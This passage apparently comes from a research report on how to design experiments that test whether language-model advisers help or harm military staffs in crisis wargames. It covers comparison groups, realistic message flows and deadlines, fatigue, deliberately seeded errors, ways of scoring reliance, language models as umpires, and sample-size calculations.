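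The extra analyst provides 18 of the 20 points, so most of the model's benefit might come from having another member on the team. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), a study of how people and AI agents manage an emergency together, shows why a group with an extra analyst is needed. It compares three people working alone with three working alongside five AI agents. If the larger group does better, the reason could be the AI or the extra capacity. A study with analysts should use several, since one unusually good analyst would distort the result. The analysts should get the same documents as the model and answer through the same chat window. Even if analysts and models are equally helpful, armed forces might prefer the model because experienced analysts are scarce.

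Running the model alone costs little and shows what the people contribute. In the invented results, the model detects the misleading report 70% of the time and the assisted teams only 60%, so some teams must be rejecting good advice or never asking for it. The model needs the same information as the teams. Researchers also have to decide what to do when it leaves part of a question unanswered, as GPT-4 did at George Mason. The organisers there chose not to ask again, although a real staff officer probably would have.

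*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* also includes a group in which the AI agents write one complete plan and a human commander may only accept or reject it. This group is worth copying, because a headquarters under pressure might end up working that way. But it is a weak baseline for the system the study proposes, because a commander who wants to change one detail has to reject the whole plan and the agents then start from scratch.

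The right baseline also depends on what AI the headquarters already uses. Some Pentagon offices reportedly expect staff to run every product through AI before submitting it. For these offices, a comparison with a team that has no AI would show how the technology has changed their decisions, but a comparison with a team using the current system would be a better guide to whether they should buy a new one.

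Researchers should include every team they assigned to the adviser in the comparison, even those that barely used it. If only the more skilled teams keep using the model, as may have happened at the Marine Corps college, leaving out the others would exaggerate its benefit.

Each additional group also needs more teams. A first study with enough human teams for only two groups should probably compare a model adviser with no adviser, and run the model alone as well. Nobody has yet established how large the total effect of a model adviser is, so it is too early to use most of the teams to measure the separate parts of that effect.

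### Teams that do worse than their model

In the invented results, people with a model do better than people without one but worse than the model alone. Experiments outside the military have often found the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

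Teams of people and AI did better at creating content than at making decisions, where they tended to do worse than the better partner alone. Adding the AI usually helped when people were the stronger partner, but when the AI was stronger, adding people usually made the result worse. A likely reason is that people can't reliably tell when the AI is right and they are wrong.

The experiments predate today's models, but newer work has found similar results. Even with the richest advice, the people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* succeeded less often (66.9%) than they would have by always following the adviser (75%). Córdova and colleagues found that AI improved group hiring decisions, which fits the finding that people usually do better with AI than without it, but their experiment cannot show whether the groups did better than a model would have alone.

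If DASH 3 followed this pattern, operators with the best tool would have scored between 48% and 97%. The pattern depends on the AI being better at the task, and a tool that does well on a prepared briefing may do much worse when the information is incomplete or false, so these scores would not show that removing the people gives the best plans. Many crisis decisions, such as whether to blockade a port, have no agreed score, but researchers can still measure how much more often teams with the adviser choose a blockade than teams without it.

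## Information flow and time pressure

Most crisis simulations give every player the same short, accurate briefing. In a real crisis, a staff receives dozens of messages over several hours. Some are late, some are wrong, and the enemy may have planted a few of them. The staff has to write its own briefing from these messages and might well ask a language model to help, so researchers who give players a finished briefing have already done much of the adviser's work.

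### What a staff receives

Messages rarely arrive in the order of the events they describe. Suppose a coastguard reports at 10:00 that a foreign squadron has left port. At 11:00 a report written at 09:00 arrives, placing the ships at anchor. A model could help by sorting reports by time of observation. If it assumed that the last report to arrive was the most recent, it would wrongly tell the staff that the squadron had returned. Reports also leave things out, such as whether the ships carry troops. A good adviser would list these unknowns, but a model may fill them in with plausible guesses that read like the rest of its summary.

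When reports contradict each other, the staff needs to know how reliable each source is, but a short summary can drop that detail, and readers may not look for it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer. They worked from seven documents, some of them untrustworthy, and some participants could ask a chatbot about the documents. Among people with 30 minutes, those with the chatbot throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for those without it. The effect is modest. The researchers never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in testing, so its users may have paid less attention to where claims came from.

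An enemy can make a claim seem better supported by repeating it. Suppose a staff puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and a report of an attack is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is. One report raises the chance to 25%, and five independent reports raise it to 96%. If all five repeat one rumour, the chance should stay at 25%. A model that reads every message could notice that the five share a source, or it could present them as five confirmations.

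If the model runs on a network cleared only for secret material, an officer can't show it a top-secret intercept, so it advises without it. The officer has to allow for the gap, perhaps without being able to explain it to colleagues. Researchers can imitate this without real secrets by marking some messages red and forbidding players to enter them into the model.

A model that reads only written messages also misses anything that people only say aloud. An allied officer might mention on the phone that an exercise is under way, which would explain the alarm, but the model would keep warning of an attack. The staff may also lose access to the model. Army Times reports that an Army headquarters in Vicenza, Italy, used Maven in a wargame and explored what would happen if the AI went offline. A study could cut the connection halfway through to see whether the team still understands its own plan.

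### A deadline on the decision

Time pressure can mean a deadline on the decision, too little time to check the advice, or fatigue over several days. For example, a team with an hour to decide has only one minute to check a summary that arrives at minute 59. A study should vary these three pressures separately, because each calls for a different remedy. The deadline may also be outside anyone's control, as in nuclear early warning, where Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini describe the shortage of time as inherent in the situation. In other crises, a headquarters may be able to slow down.

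The nuclear-warning experiment gave everyone 105 seconds, so it can't show the effect of the deadline. Zhi and colleagues gave people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision, and also varied when the chatbot was available. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about sources, and lost points for faults such as invented facts.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
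|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began without it. The overall reversal is statistically strong, but the difference between having the chatbot from the start and not having it at all was not significant at either length. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think before they consult a model, which fits the 30-minute results but may be wrong for a very short deadline. However, the participants worked alone, and the score rewarded the number of arguments, not the quality of the decision.

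The military evidence covers much shorter deadlines. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers, playing drone operators, 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. It reported no effect of the shorter limit or of AI advice on how often they attacked, but both made participants feel slightly less responsible. An overall attack rate can hide mistakes, because wrongful attacks and wrongful refusals may cancel out.

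*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar drone task in which some of the advice was obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect. Obvious errors may be easy to spot even in a hurry, so the result may not apply to a mistake that is hard to notice in a long summary.

### Time to check the advice

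A short deadline can make people rely more on advice by weakening their own judgement, even if they have plenty of time to consider the advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer from a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and had unlimited time to give a final answer. They changed their minds in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look.

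Relying more on the system was mostly sensible, because people's own answers got worse when they had less time to look at the faces. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but there were only two errors at each viewing time. The faces had also disappeared before the advice came, so nobody could look again to check.

An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing this. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in pathology. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate, and they relied more on the AI when they worked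 against a timer. In both experiments, however, the time limit applied to the whole task, not just to checking the advice.

Three groups of teams would separate the two. Each group gets the same reports at the start and the same advice later, but on a different schedule:

| Time before the advice | Time to check it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
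| 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |

Teams with 50 minutes to check and teams with 15 minutes both have 10 minutes alone with the reports, so if the 50-minute teams catch more errors, the likely reason is the extra checking time. If the teams that wait 55 minutes for the advice also catch more errors than the 15-minute teams, the likely reason is that they had longer to form their own view.

### Fatigue

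Tired people may lean more on advice, especially poor advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the distances between European cities and then saw another person's estimate. Students who had been awake for 24 hours moved 43% of the way towards the advice, and rested students moved 34%. The difference was clearest with the weaker of two advisers (34% against 22%).

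Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 military personnel awake for over 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats, with software marking possible targets. The participants found about 79% of the targets when rested and 78% at the end, but their trust in the software fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Everyone did the late-night sessions last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue. The software gave no detectable benefit when people were rested.

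Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch observed in 2009 that tired operators compensated by looking up more information, which should make them better at catching a machine's errors. It is therefore unclear from the evidence whether a tired staff would trust a model too much or too little. The students and the sonar operators may have differed because the students knew how their advisers ranked, while the operators had seen the software raise many false alarms.

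Fatigue could also make it harder for people to change their minds. The review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* describes evidence that people short of sleep make poorer use of the results of earlier choices when they choose again. A correction to a report is a different kind of feedback, but a tired staff might be similarly slow to drop a false warning. A nap may not fix this. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people still made more errors after a three-hour sleep, but recovered after a night with eight hours in bed.

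### A false warning, minute by minute

In this hypothetical crisis, a commander has to decide whether to bomb a neighbour's missile launchers before they can fire.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A listening post reports an intercepted order to fuel the missiles and marks it "single source, unconfirmed". |
| 2 | The model's summary says that the neighbour is fuelling its missiles. It leaves out the note about the source. |
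| 4 | An intelligence officer briefs the commander from the summary, and planners start preparing a strike. |
| 10 | The listening post sends a correction: the order was part of an exercise. |
| 13 | The intelligence officer reaches the correction, which was waiting behind other messages. |
| 17 | Having found every document that repeats the warning, the officer tells the commander and the planners. |

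The commander hears the correction at minute 17. A team with 15 minutes has already decided by then, while a team with 60 minutes has 43 minutes left. Under the 15-minute limit, the officer could interrupt at minute 13 instead, but the commander would then have two minutes to reconsider a nearly ready strike without knowing how much of the plan depends on the intercept.

The longer deadline helps only if the correction reaches the model. Otherwise, later summaries may keep repeating the warning. By minute 40, the warning might also appear in the intelligence estimate, the strike plan and a draft message to the capital. An officer who found it in all three could take it for a well-established fact.

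An unassisted team might do better here because it is slower. If its officers need 12 minutes to write the first summary by hand, the correction arrives before they brief the commander. If the warning were real, the same delay could be disastrous. Researchers should therefore also run the crisis with a true warning, and with a false correction planted by the enemy, so that teams can't succeed by believing every correction.

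Running each version with and without a model, at both deadlines, would show whether the model does more harm than good when time is short. It would also test the prediction by Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts that AI could slow decisions down.

### Using a model to run the game

A language model could let a small team write all these messages and answer the players' questions. In a two-week exercise at the Army Command and General Staff College, a model played a corps headquarters for 61 students, who acted as the staff of a division below it. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) reports that a single medical officer with limited experience of targeting ran the headquarters with the model's help, producing daily updates on three divisions, assessments of damage to the enemy, and reports of events such as a mass migration behind the lines.

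The model also gave the students more to read. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but now averaged 20. In an experiment with the same deadline, longer summaries would leave less time to check each claim. The organisers also fed the model's summaries back into it, which Thad Weist, the article's author, credits for forecasts reaching five days ahead. But an invented detail could also be fed back and then mistaken for evidence. Weist warns that models can invent damage assessments and that officers under time pressure may accept them uncritically.

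In a George Mason University wargame in November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The players had deliberately incomplete information, received new intelligence during the game, and had 30 minutes a turn to agree on a response. Some felt constantly pressured by how quickly the model replied. Wolfe's report is inconsistent about how much time the game represented. The main text gives roughly 24 hours for all five turns, but an appendix gives 24 hours for each. A study of time pressure would have to settle this beforehand, since 30 minutes of discussion could represent about five hours or a whole day.

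The person supervising the model checked only for obvious errors, and some errors got through. The model offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and justified a safety zone by citing a maritime convention that does not provide for such a zone. The Latvian attaché caught the legal mistake. In a study of advice, such errors would be a serious problem, because players could not tell whether a false claim was Russian deception or a fault in the game.

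Neither exercise tested a model adviser. If researchers add one and have the same model play the adversary, they introduce a confound. The adviser may predict the adversary's moves unusually well because it would make the same moves itself, so the advice would seem to help the team more than it would against a real opponent. The adviser and the adversary could also overlook the same options. Wolfe's Russia never made a direct nuclear threat, probably in part because its instructions penalised escalation, so an adviser that never considered such threats would have looked competent in that game.

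Using models from different developers as adviser and adversary would help, though they may have learned similar habits from similar text. Before recruiting players, researchers could ask each candidate adviser to predict each candidate adversary's moves. If an adviser predicted only its own copy well, they would know not to use the same model in both roles. The same precaution applies when a model plays headquarters.

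### Realism and control

A live flow of information makes an experiment harder to control and repeat. If a model writes new messages in response to each team, the teams soon face different crises, as the two councils did in George Mason's 2023 game. Teams also differ by chance in who reads which message first, and this noise can hide the adviser's effect. A short, fixed briefing avoids both problems.

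But scripted messages can also be realistic. Researchers could draft them with a model, have experts correct them, and deliver each one at the same minute in every game. Two studies controlled what people saw while keeping the messiness of real information. Zhi and colleagues gave everyone the same seven documents, including untrustworthy ones, and scored the essays against a list of valid arguments. Smith and colleagues added artificial targets to sonar data from practice missions and kept the software's behaviour the same in every session.

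A fixed script, however, can't change with the players' decisions. A team that bombs the launchers at minute 12 should not receive a report at minute 20 that the launchers are still fuelling. Ending the game at the first major decision avoids this problem, but researchers then don't learn what the team would do next. Researchers who need later turns could write a few branches in advance.

Conversation with the adviser is harder to standardise, because each team will ask different questions. Researchers could fix the adviser's first summary, including its mistake, and let the model answer freely after that. Every assisted team would then start with the same bad advice, and the questions each team asked would be part of the results. A first study could include a dropped source note and a late correction, which are easy to script and likely to matter, and leave classification levels and sleep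 deprivation for later studies.

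## What to measure and how many teams are needed

When a crisis game ends, researchers have each team's plan and, if they kept good records, its discussion and its questions to the model. To compare teams, they must score this material, but a decision such as a blockade has no known correct answer, because the crisis never happened and whoever ran the game invented the rival's response. Even in a real crisis, historians see only the result of the option the government chose.

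The outcome of a game is a poor guide to the quality of a team's decisions. A team that puts the chance of an attack at 10% and waits may have decided well, even if game control then announces an attack.

Some questions within the crisis have correct answers, such as whether five reports share one source or whether the aircraft have enough fuel to return. Researchers can score answers to these questions against a key, but they need other measures for the decision itself.

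### Four measures and their weaknesses

The simplest measure is escalation on a fixed scale. A preset list of actions, like the one in Schneider and colleagues' game, makes teams easy to compare, but it hides differences, since bombing an empty radar site and bombing a barracks may both count as an air strike. Schneider and colleagues also had teams describe their plans in words, which can show such differences. Adding up points can also give similar totals to actions that few people would call nearly equal. On the scale that Rivera and colleagues used, two violent actions score 56 and one nuclear attack scores 60.

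A yes-or-no threshold, such as whether the team ordered an attack, requires no adding up. It works only if some teams cross it and others don't. In Schneider and colleagues' game, only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons even after the invasion, so nuclear use would be a poor threshold. A third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario, so an adviser could raise or lower that figure.

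Researchers could also let teams write their plans in free text. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, compared free-text plans written by language models, using a program that scores how much two texts differ in meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In their tests, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. A score like this could show whether teams with the same adviser write more similar plans than teams without one. It can't show which plans are more aggressive, so people would still have to read them.

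Expert judges can rate the quality of a plan without knowing which teams had the model. In one medical trial, three doctors who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Military judges could likewise score the reasoning as well as the answer, for example by checking whether a plan deals with the evidence against it. However, experts disagree, and may prefer plans that resemble what they would have written. They may also reward good prose, which a model can easily produce.

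Counting the seeded errors that a team catches comes closest to having an answer key. Researchers deliberately place these errors in the model's advice, so they know each one is wrong. But a seeded error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and a team that distrusts everything the model writes will catch it without any skill.

Finally, researchers can record how many options the team seriously considered, whether anyone objected, and how the team used its time. These measures of process help explain the other results, but none is good or bad by itself. A team that decides in 20 minutes instead of 40 may be efficient, or may have stopped checking. Observers also have to agree on what counts as an objection. Private surveys help because they can reveal arguments that don't appear in the team's plan. One player in Schneider and colleagues' study reported being "overruled and impeached as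 head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

### Scoring reliance

Seeded errors are most informative when researchers also score how the team responds to good advice. Each piece of advice then falls into one of four boxes. The percentages below come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The first figure in each box is for the plainest form of advice and the second is for the richest.

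| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 50.8% → 58.0% | 24.2% → 17.0% |
| Advice is wrong | 14.1% → 16.1% | 10.9% → 8.9% |

Richer advice moved people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Measuring only the top row would have shown a benefit, and measuring only the bottom row would have shown harm. Across the whole experiment, people rejected advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes, so rejecting advice is not a sign of good judgement.

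The table still leaves out what people thought before they saw the advice. Suppose a team already believes that an exercise is the start of an attack, the model wrongly agrees, and the team keeps its view. The table counts this as accepting wrong advice, although the advice may have changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten scored reliance this way. Another ten used a stricter method, which records each person's first judgement and counts only the cases where it differed from the machine's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results. Someone who starts wrong can switch to the right advice or keep their wrong answer, and someone who starts right can keep their answer or switch to the wrong advice.

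The stricter method discards the cases where the model confirms a team's mistake, and those may be important. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured reliance for teams instead of individuals, in a question-answering game with two AI helpers. The AI led teams to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. But when a team was wrong, one helper agreed with it and the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to take the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A crisis study should therefore report cases of agreement separately instead of dropping them.

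Asking a team for a first judgement can change how it behaves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by using the unassisted group for comparison. For example, if 20% of unassisted teams believe a false claim and 44% do when the model's summary supports it, the increase is 24 percentage points. Since 80% of teams would have rejected the claim without the model, the estimated acceptance rate is 24/80, or 30%. This is a rate for the group and can't be applied to any one team. The method also counts movement away from the advice as zero, which would inflate the estimate in a small study because chance movements towards the advice would count and those away from it would not.

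### What kind of error to plant

The medical trial with the three judges is also a good example of seeded errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. Half could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT. The other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the second group's average includes some doctors who never saw an error.

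The trial is convincing evidence that bad advice harms the judgment of trained people who are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because no group received the same errors from a human colleague. The trial also had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without the model.

The number of errors matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, in part because the system was simulated. A tool that is wrong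 in 30% of cases might also make its users warier than one that is wrong in 2%. A single error among many sound claims is more realistic for a headquarters, but it yields only one yes-or-no result per team.

Giving every team the same error would be risky. In the used-car experiment, success varied widely from car to car but hardly at all from person to person. If the same is true of crisis teams, one unusually obvious error could make every team look vigilant. Researchers could write four or five errors and give each team one at random.

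Some of these errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions. People also find it hard to notice missing information, such as a source note left out of a summary.

### Umpires and judges

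If players' moves have consequences, someone has to decide what they are. Wargamers call this adjudication, and it can distort a comparison between teams with and without a model's help. For example, an umpire who lets the assisted teams' blockades succeed more often will make the model's advice look better than it was.

Wargamers have argued for two centuries about how far umpires should follow fixed rules. In the 1820s, umpires settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many preferred their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much the choice matters when the umpire is a language model. The test used 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. Each action came with a player's estimate of its chance of success, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Under rigid adjudication, a formula turned the estimate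 into a target for the die. Under semi-rigid adjudication, a model could adjust the formula's result, and under free adjudication the model set the target itself.

Epstein kept every die roll the same, so only the ruling could change a result. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The formula set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

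When Epstein ran the same model on the same actions again, 3–6% of the results changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14–16% under free adjudication. When one company's model was replaced with another's, the share of results that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher than in a second run, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Most of these changes were not visible in the totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the formula's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because the reversals mostly cancelled out. Such changes could still overturn a conclusion, since one of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time Epstein re-ran a judge.

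These figures measure how stable the rulings are, not how good they are. Epstein had no human umpires to compare with the models, and a formula that starts from the player's own estimate can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Epstein also founded the company that runs these exercises, and it could profit from wider use of the methods. Still, the finding about free adjudication is large and appeared with both models.

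A study of advisers can avoid most of the problem by scoring each team's plan before anyone adjudicates it. Schneider and colleagues had no adjudication. Researchers who want several turns can use fixed rules wherever possible, have the umpire rule twice on a sample of moves, and publish how often the two rulings differ and how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

Models can also judge plan quality, and they are cheap and don't tire, but they miss a lot. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted one error in each of seven copies of a project that model graders had marked at 95%. One copy had a false headline finding, and another described an association as a cause. Only one error substantially lowered the mark. It was an extreme one, in which the project presented random numbers as real measurements, and one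 grader still gave that copy 100%.

Epstein cites research showing that model judges favour text they wrote themselves. That would be a serious fault here, because the assisted teams' plans may contain the adviser's own sentences. Persuasive writing might also sway a model judge. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) sets up a test of this in a role-playing game by describing a player's action in persuasive language and checking whether the model still asks for a dice roll when the rules require one. Researchers could run a similar test on a few plans before trusting a model to mark them. For now, it is safer for models to flag possible errors and for human experts, who don't know which teams had the adviser, to set the marks.

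### An illustrative study

The study described here is a hypothetical example. Each team has five officers, covering command, intelligence, operations, logistics and law. The two scenarios, a naval stand-off near an island and a troop build-up on a land border, have the same length and number of messages. Researchers randomly assign each team to play with or without a model adviser.

At minute 40, each team commits to a plan, which the researchers score for escalation and the judges score for quality. At minute 45, the model sends an update with one deliberate error. The update states that the rival has moved missiles out of storage, but the original report describes an unarmed training unit. Unassisted teams receive only the report. All teams give their final orders at minute 60. The researchers introduce the error after the first plan because the main comparison would otherwise measure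 the effect of an adviser they had made faulty.

The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect the study should be able to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect (the power).

Suppose 30% of unassisted teams escalate and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of teams in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average:

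*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For proportions of 0.3 and 0.5, the required sample is (1.358 + 0.571)² ÷ 0.04, or about 93 teams per group. The study needs 186 teams of five, or 930 players.

A study needs fewer teams if it measures a score rather than a yes-or-no result, because a score carries more information. Researchers usually express differences between scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. If plan scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, half a standard deviation is 5 points. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 63 teams per group, a figure that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* also gives. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many teams.

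The best way to reduce the number of teams needed is to have every team play both scenarios, one with the model and one without. This crossover design compares each team with itself, so differences in skill between teams matter much less. The number of teams needed is (1 − *r*) × 126 ÷ 2, where 126 is the total for two separate groups and *r* is the correlation between a team's two scores. If *r* is 0.5, about 32 teams are enough. Medical researchers use the same formula. *The effect of aqueous extract of Iranian oak (Quercus brantii)* used it to cut the number of patients from 77 to 35, even after allowing for dropouts.

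| What the study should detect | How each team plays | Teams | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rising from 30% to 50% | Once, with or without the model | 186 | 930 |
| Half a standard deviation in plan quality | Once, with or without the model | 126 | 630 |
| Half a standard deviation in plan quality | Twice, once each way | About 32 | 160 |
| 0.8 standard deviations in plan quality | Once, with or without the model | 48 | 240 |

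The figure of 32 teams depends on a guess, because the correlation for crisis teams is unknown. If the correlation were 0.2, the study would need 51 teams. A pilot with a dozen unassisted teams playing both scenarios would give a rough estimate of it.

Unreliable scoring raises all these numbers. Suppose a judge who marked the same plans twice would change 15% of the verdicts on whether a team had escalated, about the rate Epstein found under free adjudication. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, the measured gap between 30% and 50% would shrink from 20 points to about 17, and the study would need 135 teams per group instead of 93. If the judge changed only 5% of verdicts, the study would need 104.

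### Carry-over between scenarios

A crossover design assumes that the first game doesn't affect the second, but a team that plays with the model first may learn something from it and use that in the second game. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the same problem in medicine, where a drug that is still working when a patient switches to a placebo can make the placebo look effective.

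Suppose the model adds 10 points to a plan's score, and half the teams play with it first. If those teams keep 4 of the points in their unassisted game, perhaps because they learned from the model to list the enemy's options, they show a difference of only 6 points. The other teams show 10, so the average difference is 8. Splitting the order this way balances out the effect of practice, but it doesn't remove this bias.

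A gap of a few weeks between games would help. The researchers should wait until both games are over before telling teams about the seeded error, or the teams will look for another one in the second game. As a check, the researchers can compare teams on their first game alone. With 32 teams, this comparison has 16 in each group and can detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

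The scenarios must also be equally tense. In Schneider and colleagues' game, the share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% in the first scenario to 81% in the second, which was designed to be more dangerous. A gap that large would hide the effect of most advisers. Half the teams should therefore have the model in the naval crisis and the other half in the border crisis.

### What counts as one result

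When five officers write a plan together, the study gets one observation of a plan. Their survey answers aren't independent either, because they heard the same arguments. If teammates' answers correlate at 0.5, 240 players in teams of five provide about as much information as 80 people working separately. Researchers who treated them as 240 independent results would be more likely to report effects that don't exist.

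Repeated decisions by the same person are also linked. *Bridging the experience gap* collected 960 decisions from 48 doctors, who each answered 20 questions. It grouped the answers by doctor in its analysis, because a doctor who is careless on one question is likely to be careless on the others.

Researchers can't make up for a shortage of teams by running the model more often. Suppose 12 of 24 assisted teams accept the seeded error. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and 10,000 more runs of the model would not narrow that range, because they would add no new teams. Repeated runs would help show whether the advice the teams saw was typical of the model. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models gave substantially different advice when asked the same question again, and that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the advice even more.

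### What to register in advance

A study with four measures and several ways to score each will probably find an apparent effect by chance. Even with one score per measure, if the measures were unrelated and the model had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 19%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming one main measure and publishing their plan before the first game. *Trust or Verify?*, the registry entry for the trial with the Pakistani doctors, describes the two groups and the deliberate errors.

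For the illustrative study, the plan should state which actions count as escalation, how many teams will play, and that every team stays in its assigned group, even if it ignores the model. It should fix the model's version, instructions and settings. It should also define what counts as catching the error. A team might ask about the missiles, remove them from its plan, or merely act as if it had never read the claim. If researchers choose between these definitions after seeing the results, they can make the teams look more or less alert. Since players might find the plan online, the wording of the error should stay private until the last game ends.

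The plan should also give the smallest effect the study can reliably detect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a good example. Showing people the separate assessments behind the advice raised their success rate by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 3.7 points or more, so the researchers did not claim there was no effect.

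### Making do with fewer teams

A study is unlikely to recruit 930 officers. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams, and the largest game discussed here had 115. Two groups of 24 teams can detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, adding AI improved people's performance by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, and a study with 48 teams would have only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

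Rare outcomes are impractical to study, since detecting a doubling of nuclear use from 9% to 18% would take about 225 teams per group. But the crossover version of the study, in which each team plays under both conditions, needs only 160 players, fewer than the 214 whom Lamparth and colleagues recruited. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends this design when few groups are available. Teams could also play under each condition more than once. The formula in *N-of-1 Design and Its Applications to Personalized Treatment Studies* shows that repeats reduce the number of participants needed, though a team on its fourth crisis may no longer behave like one facing its first.

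A small study can also test for an effect that is likely to be large. For example, wrong suggestions cut the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 60 percentage points. If 20% of teams accepted a false claim from a human analyst and 60% accepted it from a model, 23 teams per group would be enough to detect the difference. That study would fit within 48 teams and include the human comparison that the trial with the doctors lacked.

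The most practical way to get enough teams to measure the effect on escalation is to pool games. Schneider and colleagues reached 580 players by running the same game 12 times, at 11 sites that included military colleges, universities and a virtual version. Playing both scenarios took about three hours. Of the players, 56% reported at least 15 years' experience and 18% were at student or entry level. Mixing experience levels is acceptable if researchers randomly assign teams within each site to play with or without a model, so that no site supplies only assisted teams.

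Eight sites with 24 teams each would provide 192 teams, just over the 186 that the study needs. All the sites would have to use the same messages, scoring and pinned version of the model. They would also have to finish faster than Schneider and colleagues, whose games took two years, or the results would describe a model that headquarters had already replaced.

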